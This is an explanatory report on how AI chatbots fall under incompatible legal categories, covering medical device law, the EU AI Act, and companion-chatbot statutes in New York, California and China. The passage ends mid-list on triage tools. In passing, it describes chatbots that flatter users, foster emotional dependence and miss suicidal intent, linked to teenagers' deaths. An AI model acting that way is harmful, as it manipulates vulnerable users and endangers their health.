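# Why regulators classify the same AI capability under incompatible legal categories

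## What does it mean to classify an AI system in law, and when are two classifications incompatible?

Classifying a product in law means deciding which rules govern it. Each legal category, such as medical device, search engine or investment adviser, places a product under particular duties and a particular regulator. Legislators designed most of these categories for single-purpose products, but an AI system that converses in ordinary language can do the work of several. The same system may therefore be a medical device in one country, an unregulated consumer app in a second and an online content service in a third.

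A company builds an emotional support chatbot by licensing another company's large language model and adding a memory, a persona and an interface. The chatbot talks with the user each evening, recalls earlier conversations, suggests breathing exercises and answers questions about sleep, symptoms and medicines. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers it if the maker intends it to treat or monitor an illness. In the United States, the statutory definition of a device excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, so the same chatbot, sold for relaxation, could be an ordinary consumer app. At least fifteen US states have enacted laws on chatbots, some of them on companion chatbots, which sustain an ongoing, emotionally responsive relationship with a user. A version that searches the web might count as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU's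 AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, also apply. *AI chatbot regulatory developments*, by Jones and Wirz, compares the result to a Matryoshka doll, except that a chatbot's nested layers of law all apply at once.

Some categories exclude each other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, notes in its guidance *General Wellness* (2026) that a product that counts as a device is generally outside the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority over consumer products.

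### Qualification and risk class

Classifying a system involves two decisions. The first, called qualification, is whether the system falls within a category. The second is its risk class, which determines how strictly it is regulated within that category. The two decisions depend on different facts, and EU device law is a clear example.

The 2019 edition of *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* sets out five steps for deciding whether a product qualifies as medical device software. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents EU member states and is chaired by the European Commission. First, the product must be software. Second, it must not be an accessory to a device or software that drives one, since those follow their own route. Third, it must do more with data than store, transmit or look it up. Fourth, it must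 act for the benefit of individual patients, which rules out medical atlases and population statistics. Fifth, it must have a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The support chatbot probably passes the first four steps, because it stands alone, composes new answers from what the user types, and addresses one person at a time. Whether it qualifies would then depend on whether it has a medical purpose.

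The Medical Device Coordination Group's 2025 revision keeps the rule that risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for whether software qualifies as a medical device. A chatbot that gives reckless advice about medicines can therefore stay outside device law if it has no medical purpose. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), a legal and design analysis of a chatbot for stroke survivors, states that a fertility calculator using a validated formula falls inside device law, in the lowest class.

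EU medical device law sorts products into four risk classes, with higher classes for products whose wrong answers could do more damage. Manufacturers certify products in the lowest class themselves. Products in the other three classes need a review before sale by a notified body, an inspection organisation designated by public authorities.

The AI Act has the same two-part structure. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a company first establishes that its product is an AI system as the Act defines it, then examines what the product is for. The strictest tier is banned practices, followed by high-risk systems, systems whose makers must be transparent with users, and everything else. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside check, because it protects the safety of such a product, or because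 its use appears on a list that includes hiring, education and credit.

These decisions determine which regulator is responsible and when it carries out its checks. A notified body examines a medical device before anyone may buy it. A very large search engine is already running when its extra duties under the Digital Services Act begin, and its provider must then assess risks, undergo audits and give researchers access to data. Penalties vary by tier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) lists maximum fines under the AI Act of €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. The category also affects liability, because each statute makes someone responsible for the product. Under the GDPR this is the controller, who decides why and how to use the personal data, and under device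 law it is chiefly the manufacturer.

### The features on which categories turn

In product law, classification usually depends most on a product's intended purpose ("intended use" in US law), which is the use its maker declares in the labelling, instructions and marketing. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden stick. The same stick is a food accessory when sold for popsicles but a medical device when sold for pressing down the tongue during an examination.

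For the support chatbot in the United States, three lines in an app store listing could produce three legal positions:

- "Helps you manage stress" is a general wellness claim, and Congress removed software with such purposes from the definition of a device in 2016.
- "Tracks your sleep and exercise, which may help you live well with anxiety" mentions a condition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* puts software of this sort under enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated choice not to enforce requirements against products that fall within its law. The FDA does not intend to check such products for registration, premarket notification, manufacturing quality or the reporting of injuries.
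- "Helps treat an anxiety disorder" goes beyond the wellness policy, and the ordinary device rules apply.

The two lighter positions are open only to products the FDA regards as low-risk. A product's setting, like the wording of its claims, can change its classification. Marsfeldt and colleagues judge that a chatbot a hospital gives to patients at discharge will probably count as part of their treatment, even if it offers only general information, while a functionally identical one in an app store, with no claims about disease, may fall outside device law.

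A functional test classifies a system by what it does or how people foreseeably use it, whatever its maker declares. The Digital Services Act, for example, defines a search engine as any service that lets users, at least in principle, search the whole web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes how OpenAI's chatbot came to fit that definition once it had web access. Adding web search to the support chatbot could bring it under the same definition, even if its marketing stayed the same.

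Device regulators also consider function, as evidence of what a maker really intends. Marsfeldt and colleagues argue that an "AI doctor" that only explains general facts is legally an educator and typically falls outside EU device law, whereas a modestly branded assistant that assesses a user's own symptoms has taken on a clinical role. The FDA likewise withholds wellness status from any product whose interface or functions include treatment guidance. The support chatbot's answers about medicines could therefore undo the effect of its careful listing. Branding and legal status can differ widely. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a September 2024 count in which none of 1,055 customised health chatbots had approval under EU, US or Australian device law, although 59 per cent presented themselves as some kind of medical expert. Four legal scholars reviewed the paper's conclusions about borderline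 designs over three rounds, but those conclusions are still informed opinion. Regulators may disagree, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable use. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "intended purpose" is tied to the provider's own materials, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is predictable use outside that purpose. These definitions are hard to apply to a general chatbot because its maker may declare no particular purpose. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines give weight to whether a provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses.

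Other duties arise from the content a system produces. The AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, meaning generated images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case at length. The support chatbot could fall under a law of this kind without any change to its code if it produced sexual role play in response to users' prompts.

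The provider's status determines who carries the duties, and sometimes whether anyone does. Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, so a clinic that offers the support chatbot to patients is a deployer but a person who talks to it at home is not. A distributor who rebrands a system becomes its provider (Darapaneni et al.). If the chatbot were high-risk and a health insurer resold it under its own brand, the insurer would owe every provider duty, including those on design and documentation, for software it had not altered.

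Technology matters most under the AI Act, which covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, following the Commission's guidelines, lists inference as one of seven elements of the definition. A chatbot that follows fixed decision trees does not infer in this way, so Marsfeldt and colleagues place it outside the Act even when it is a medical device. Adding any machine learning component would bring it under the Act. To take the support chatbot outside the Act, its maker would have to rebuild it, not just change its slogan or brand name, although users might notice little beyond stiffer conversation.

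The number of users usually sets the tier within a category. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that the European Commission had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status that begins at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the users of its search function at 159.1 million. They add that most people use ChatGPT for conversation, which need not involve a web search, and that nobody yet knows whether the chat function will be designated separately. A support chatbot with web search and 44 million users would owe the general duties of a search engine. At 46 million, it would meet the threshold for the strictest tier even if its code had not changed.

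### Sectoral and horizontal law

Sectoral law governs one field, such as medicine or finance, while horizontal law governs a technology or practice in every field, as the AI Act does for AI and the GDPR does for personal data. Countries combine the two differently, and the consequences of failing to qualify for a sectoral category also vary between countries.

Suppose neither the EU nor India classifies the support chatbot as a medical device. In the EU, its maker must still tell users they are talking to an AI and needs a lawful basis for recording the health details they confide. Marsfeldt and colleagues regard explicit consent as often the only reliable basis. In India, where Darapaneni and colleagues find no AI statute, the data protection act would apply, along with official guidelines and advisories. Much more law therefore applies to the chatbot in the EU than in India, even though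 its device status is the same.

Legislators can also link the two kinds of law. A medical device that needs assessment by a notified body is automatically a high-risk system under the AI Act. One notified body may carry out both assessments in a single procedure if it is designated under both laws. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

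### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act also separates the product people use from the trained model inside it. The Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products.

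Two companies therefore have separate duties for the support chatbot. The developer of the language model must supply technical documentation, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training used at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate it, test it against attack and report incidents. These duties apply whatever the app is for, while those of the app's maker, which is the provider of the system, depend heavily on the app's purpose.

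The distinction between AI systems and AI models is poorly defined. Article 3 defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 policy and standards documents, and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

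Where the law draws the line between an app and its underlying model can decide a case. In the AlienChat prosecution, the court held the app's developers at fault, rather than the model's developer, because it found that components of the app had elicited the obscene output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the country over the personal data used to train the model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues observe that the data may have remained embedded in the model. Two regulators with the same complaint about the support chatbot could therefore respond differently, one by ordering changes to the app and the other by pursuing the model's developer.

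### Three degrees of incompatibility

The same chatbot can be a medical device under EU law but not under US law, or the reverse, because each jurisdiction defines the term for its own purposes. For the company and its users, the important difference is in the duties that each classification imposes. There are three degrees of this difference.

In the mildest cases, the labels differ but the duties are similar. Marsfeldt and colleagues observe that a chatbot giving tailored legal advice would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, with requirements close to those for a medical device in Class IIa, the second-lowest class. The makers of the two products would follow different laws but do much the same work on risk management and accuracy. This can also happen between countries. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, as the AI Act already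 does, though the two texts classify chatbots differently.

More often the duties differ, but one company can meet them all. The same US bill would require age checks and bar minors from companion chatbots, and the AI Act's disclosure rule does not prevent a maker from doing both. Or suppose the support chatbot's maker sells it in the EU as a treatment for anxiety and in the United States as a way to relax. The EU version probably needs clinical evidence, a quality management system and a notified body's review. The US version needs none of these, but no US rule forbids a relaxation app from having them. However, the FDA does not extend wellness status to products that claim clinical accuracy or medical grade, so advertising the European certificate could make the app lose that status. The maker could avoid this by using separate listings for the two markets.

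A conflict of duties exists when obeying one jurisdiction's rule means breaking another's. One country might order the maker to keep every conversation for two years, so that inspectors can study cases of self-harm, while another orders deletion after thirty days. If each rule covers only the country's own residents, the maker can run two databases and obey both. The duties conflict when both rules apply to the same conversation, for instance because one rule depends on where the user lives and the other on where the company is located.

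Most differences between countries' laws need not create contradictory duties. Often only one country imposes a duty, so there is no second duty for it to contradict. Where both impose duties, a company can often follow the stricter rule everywhere or sell a different version in each market. Compliance can still cost enough to change what people can buy. For example, a small company that cannot afford a notified body's review may keep its chatbot out of the EU.

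## Is a companion chatbot a content service, a consumer product or a health device?

A companion chatbot generates content, reaches people as a consumer app and can affect their mental health, so lawmakers could plausibly put it in any of these categories. Since 2025, New York, California and China have instead made companion chatbots a legal category of their own. Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union mostly rely on categories that also cover very different products.

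Deaths among young users prompted much of this lawmaking. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compare the rules in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own policies. They recount the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, after sustained romantic conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and the death of the teenager Adam Raine after extensive use of ChatGPT. They caution that such cases do not establish that chatbots cause suicide in general. Because ChatGPT is a general chatbot, a legal category limited to apps sold as companions could exclude it.

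### New York and California in 2025

New York's law, in force since November 2025, regulates the "AI companion". The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines this as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. These three features are joined by "and", so a system that lacks one apparently falls outside the definition. The emotional support chatbot described earlier remembers its users and talks with them about their lives. It probably meets the definition if it opens each evening by asking how the user feels, but it may not if it waits for the user to bring up feelings.

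New York's legislature wanted to prevent suicide. An operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The enforcement clause, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), names only the state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Victims can sue under California's statute but not New York's, although Fraser and colleagues write that they can sue under both. The law firm Manatt, in *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, also finds no private right to sue in New York.

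California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has a similar aim but defines a "companion chatbot" differently, as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The test is capability, so nobody has to show that the company designed the system to simulate a relationship. The support chatbot meets this definition whether or not it asks the first question.

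The law excludes some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers, but these exclusions again depend on function. The game character must not be able to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation unrelated to the game. The speaker must not sustain a relationship or be likely to elicit emotional responses. No agency is the main enforcer of the law, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

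New York and California treat general chatbots differently because of a few words in their remaining exclusions. New York excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. California excludes a bot "used only for" listed purposes, including customer service, productivity and technical assistance.

New York's wording is close to a test of intended purpose, so OpenAI can argue that it designed and sells ChatGPT mainly as an assistant, and that users who confide in it do not change its primary purpose. The argument could still fail, because the company's own statements count as evidence of how it markets the product. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT may "act like a friend". They consider its status in New York unclear and think lawmakers or courts should resolve the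 doubt by including it.

California's exclusion depends on how a bot is used, not on the company's main purpose. If someone talks to ChatGPT every night about being lonely, it is no longer "used only for" purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, so it loses the exclusion. It must still meet the law's definition of a companion chatbot to be covered, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that the law appears to cover it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* is more cautious. It warns that compliance may depend on subjective judgements, such as whether repeated interactions amount to a "sustained" relationship, and that the uncertainty is greatest for general-purpose systems.

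The New York test is easier for a company to apply before launch, since the company knows what it designed and how it advertises. It also gives the company partial control over the classification. California's test depends on how people actually use a chatbot, which a company may discover only later and cannot fully control.

### The 2026 laws on minors

Both states passed stricter laws in the autumn of 2026. California's came after two failed attempts. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, but promised to build on SB 243. AB 1064's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They halted it after child safety groups and others objected that such rules were better left to the legislature.

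Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot unchanged (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so its text still leaves doubt about whether general chatbots are covered. But lawmakers probably thought it covered ChatGPT, since they named it after a ChatGPT user and had OpenAI's support.

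The new law addresses a wider set of harms. From 1 July 2027, a chatbot open to children must by default keep no persistent memory of their conversations and send no push notifications. It must also limit them to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support or praising the child excessively. They must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law exempts universities that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that offer one only to staff.

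SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old duties appear to lapse six months before the new ones begin.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue over violations of some of the duties. Earlier versions of the bill would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to a minor, and would have allowed punitive damages, but the legislature dropped both provisions (CalMatters, 2026). Fraser and colleagues favour a broader version of the dropped safety requirement. They argue that chatbot providers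 should owe their users a general duty of care, because lists of specific risks will miss harms that develop slowly in a relationship.

New York changed its definition as well as its duties. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026, S9051B) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This includes the AI companions covered by the 2025 law, but without that law's exclusions.

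The law's own exemptions are much harder to meet. A customer service bot, research tool or technical assistant is exempt only if the operator offers it solely for that purpose and it cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT will discuss almost anything, so the law covers it however OpenAI markets it. A separate exemption covers tools that businesses use internally, even if those tools can respond on other topics.

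S9051B leaves the 2025 law in place, so New York will have two definitions in force from 1 January 2027, and a chatbot could meet the new one without meeting the old one. If ChatGPT falls outside the 2025 law, that law does not require OpenAI to give adult users in New York a reminder every three hours, but S9051B still requires it to keep a dozen "unsafe" features away from minors. These include claiming to be human or to have emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, flattering the user, and using personal or health information from an earlier session.

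An operator may offer these features only to users whose age it has checked and whom it does not know to be minors, so a company that doesn't check ages cannot offer them to anyone.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, cited Raine's death as a reason for it. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which responds to an earlier version, objects that the definition covers homework tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of companion chatbots. Of these tools, the enacted text excludes only those that cannot discuss other subjects. Many tutoring apps run on general language models. If such an app will also chat about football, it is a covered AI companion and is barred from remembering between sessions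 that a 12-year-old finds reading stressful.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The attorney general's office helped develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The office can issue rules that add features to the list, but it may first need to clarify some of the features already there. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

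### China: ongoing emotional interaction

China's measures also define the category by the relationship with the user, and their scope narrowed before they became final. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 27 December 2025. As translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft covers services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication styles to offer the public "emotional interactions". Its scope article lists no excluded services. Geopolitechs thought it unclear whether ordinary text chatbots or apps for spoken-language practice would count.

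The final measures, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026, apply only to *ongoing* emotional interaction. They expressly exclude services without it, such as customer service, knowledge questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The draft might have covered a talking museum guide that plays a long-dead poet for the length of a visit, but the final text probably does not. The language-practice app now likely falls outside the measures as well.

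The exclusions may not cover every product that carries one of these labels. Latham & Watkins describes them as examples of services that do not involve ongoing emotional interaction, and a work assistant that keeps up an affectionate relationship with its user would be hard to fit under that description. Providers must also carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial cyberspace authority before they add human-like interaction features to an existing service, so a general chatbot could enter the category when its maker adds a companion mode.

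The measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They address emotional dependence, psychological damage and the exploitation of vulnerable users, as well as the political and moral content that other Chinese internet rules already prohibit. They bar providers from offering minors virtual partners or family members. The draft would also have banned services that simulate older users' relatives, but according to Latham & Watkins' summary of the final text, the provisions for older users consist of guidance, risk warnings and prompt help.

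The Cyberspace Administration shares enforcement with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it. The maximum fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a provider to suspend or end the service. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, unlike China's general rules on generative AI.

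### Australia and the United Kingdom: online content

Australia regulates companion chatbots without giving them their own category. Its *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code*, in force since March 2026, covers a broad group of online services that, according to Fraser and colleagues, includes generative AI models and chatbots, pornography sites and file storage services such as Dropbox. The deciding factor is whether a service can generate harmful content or give access to it.

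Providers of generative AI must assess the risk that their system will produce restricted material, such as sexually explicit content, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, they must check users' ages and control access. If it is medium, they can either check ages or use safeguards against the harmful output.

This test does not directly cover the emotional bond between user and chatbot. A chatbot that reliably avoids sex, violence and self-harm could receive a low risk rating even if it encouraged a lonely user to talk to nobody else, while an impersonal image generator could face strict controls. Fraser and colleagues call this the code's main weakness because the harms of companion chatbots often build up over many conversations and rarely come from a single message.

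They nevertheless consider Australia's approach the most balanced of those they study. Industry drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approved and enforces it, with penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars. Unlike any US companion law, the code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These platforms must require their customers to follow Australian law, handle complaints and report to the regulator. A developer who builds a companion app on a downloaded model may therefore first encounter the code in the platform's terms of use.

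Fraser and colleagues based this verdict on legal texts, not on measurements of harm, and presented it in June 2026, before the newer US laws. At that time, New York and California relied heavily on telling users that they were talking to a machine. The three researchers doubted that this would help much, since people can become deeply attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. The two states have since adopted rules on flattery, memory and emotional reliance that are closer to what the researchers recommended.

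The United Kingdom also starts from content, but its categories left a gap. The Online Safety Act of 2023 applies mainly to services on which users can encounter each other's content, search services and publishers of pornography. A companion app that lets users share the characters they create can fall into the first group, and a chatbot that searches the web can fall into the second. The support chatbot, which talks privately with one person and searches nothing, may fit none of them. A harmful message could therefore be regulated on a social network but not when the support chatbot sends it.

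In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers subject to the Act's duties on illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces those duties. They would then cover a chatbot's own output as they already cover users' posts. Like the Australian code, the change would do little about emotional dependence that involves no illegal material.

### The EU's transparency duty and Italy's case against Replika

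The EU has no legal category for companion chatbots either. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of any AI system that interacts directly with people to ensure that users are told it is an AI, unless that is already obvious. The duty has applied since August 2026, and national authorities enforce it. It is meant to prevent deception, and it covers a bank's help desk chatbot and a virtual girlfriend alike.

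Fraser and colleagues describe companion chatbots as low-risk systems under the Act, with only basic transparency duties. That is usually the case, but the Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to a person's age or disability, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion app built to stop a distressed teenager from logging off might fall under this ban. A regulator would have to show how the app influences people and with what effect, which takes far more evidence than showing that a label is missing.

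The best-known European action against a companion chatbot used data protection law rather than either provision. Replika is an app from the US company Luka in which users create a virtual friend, partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age check, although the company said it excluded minors.

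Under the GDPR, Replika was an operation on personal data and Luka was its controller. A dating site with the same failings would have broken the same articles. The intimacy of the conversations made the case more urgent but did not determine its legal category. Using data protection law allowed the Garante to act before the AI Act existed. It also limited what the authority could demand, because a company can have a valid legal basis, a clear privacy notice and a working age check and still sell an app that makes adults dependent on it.

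Chinese officials drew a different lesson from the same case. Geopolitechs quotes Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, explaining the need for China's draft. He cited the Replika penalty and the US lawsuits against Character.AI as evidence of the dangers of human-like interaction.

### Product or speech?

In the United States, people who blame a chatbot for a death or injury often rely on product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even without proof of carelessness. Courts have usually refused to apply this law to the ideas in books, films or games, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from many kinds of liability. These claims therefore depend largely on whether a court treats a chatbot's output as part of a product or as speech.

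In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued the company behind Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, partly by arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of an effective age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

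Under this ruling, the app and its safeguards can be a product, while the content of a particular message may not be. A missing age check fairly clearly concerns the product. A chatbot's tendency to respond affectionately to users in despair is harder to classify, because its designers produced that tendency through training, but users encounter it only in the content of messages.

Character.AI and Google settled that case in January 2026, along with several other lawsuits over chatbots, so no jury or appeal court tested the ruling. A trial judge's preliminary decision does not bind other courts, so the question remains open for claims against other companies, including the Raine family's suit against OpenAI.

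State governments can also sue under consumer protection laws. Eight states did so in October 2026, accusing OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults, as Levy reported. These laws generally cover services as well as goods, so the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI could still argue that its chatbot's answers are speech. The same argument could undermine the parts of New York's new statute that restrict what a chatbot may tell a minor about its opinions or feelings. A rule against persistent memory or push notifications would be easier to defend as a rule about design.

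The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles part of the question by expressly treating software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Component makers can also be liable, which could expose the developer of the language model as well as the company that sells the app.

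Even so, the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the older directive, held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed inaccurate health advice. The maker of a companion chatbot could argue that a harmful reply is also just information. A claimant would do better to argue that the software itself was defective, for example because it failed to recognise a crisis it should have detected. European courts may draw much the same line as Judge Conway, although they start from a position more favourable to the claimant.

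Unlike the other categories, these liability rules take effect when someone is hurt and goes to court. Nobody has to register a chatbot as a product or seek approval for it as one. The same chatbot can also be a designated internet service in Australia or a companion chatbot in California.

### When companionship becomes treatment

Most companion apps stay outside medical device law because their makers promise companionship rather than treatment. But the promise of treatment is attractive because many people who want a therapist cannot get one. On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should assess generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any such device at the time.

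The FDA asked its advisory committee, whose advice is not binding, to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, and then versions with fewer limits, such as one available without a prescription and one for children. Members thought these devices could widen access to care but worried that a chatbot might miss signs of suicidal intent, give wrong advice or encourage dependence. They wanted solid clinical evidence before release, a way to bring in a human when a patient is in danger, and monitoring after release, because such a device can behave differently from one conversation to the next. They were warier of the versions for children and for use without a clinician.

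None of this would apply to a companion app whose maker makes no medical claims. A later section covers how far a disclaimer can keep a product in that position.

California's SB 1119 now ties the state's companion chatbot category to the FDA's medical device category. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's physical or mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose, regulated by the FDA as a medical device and subject to the federal health privacy law. A company that avoids medical claims to keep its app out of federal device law therefore cannot let the app act as a child's therapist in California.

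The exception requires the FDA to regulate the chatbot as a device, but not to have authorised it. A company could argue that a chatbot under enforcement discretion meets this requirement, and a prosecutor could reply that the FDA is not regulating the chatbot if it does not enforce the device rules against it. The support chatbot's maker would need to know whether the exception applies before offering even simple exercises for anxiety to a 15-year-old.

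### The main categories side by side

| Jurisdiction and law | Category | Classifying feature | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | AI companion | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Attorney general |
| New York, S9051B (from January 2027) | Covered AI companion | Ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbot | Capable of meeting social needs | Injured persons, through the courts |
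| California, SB 1119 (main duties from July 2027) | Companion chatbot open to children | Same definition as SB 243 | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
| China, 2026 measures | Human-like interaction service | Ongoing emotional interaction | Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies |
| Australia, online safety code | Designated internet service | Capacity to generate or give access to harmful content | eSafety Commissioner |
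| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | User-to-user, search or pornography service | Shared user content, search function or pornography | Ofcom |
| EU, AI Act | AI system that interacts with people | Direct interaction | National authorities |
| Italy, GDPR | Processing of personal data | Use of personal data | Garante |
| EU, Product Liability Directive | Product | Software placed on the market | Injured persons, through national courts |
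| United States, device law | Medical device | Intended use in diagnosis or treatment | FDA |

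## When does a medical triage tool count as a medical device?

A triage tool takes a person's symptoms and advises how urgently and where to seek care. EU law treats almost all of these tools as medical devices and usually requires an outside review before sale. In the United States, a triage tool for patients is normally a device too, but the FDA does not enforce the device rules against the simplest versions. Under UK guidance, most software that only directs people to a suitable service is not a medical device. In China, whether a tool is a device depends on the kind of data the software analyses.

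Infermedica, a Polish company, sells a triage tool under several of these regimes. Patients answer questions about their symptoms and medical history, and the tool compares the answers with a database of more than 850 conditions and recommends one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Patients reach it through the websites, apps and call centres of Infermedica's clients.

### The FDA's list and Infermedica's claim

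Infermedica states that its products need no FDA clearance "for now". It says their purpose in the US is to take users through questions about signs and symptoms and recommend a suitable type of health care facility. The FDA's list of software functions under enforcement discretion supports the claim, since one of its 19 examples matches the company's statement of purpose word for word. According to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), such functions may meet the definition of a device, but the agency exercises discretion because they pose a lower risk to the public.

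Avoiding clearance does not take the tool out of the device category. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the category, but only software that meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional, or supports them.
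- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

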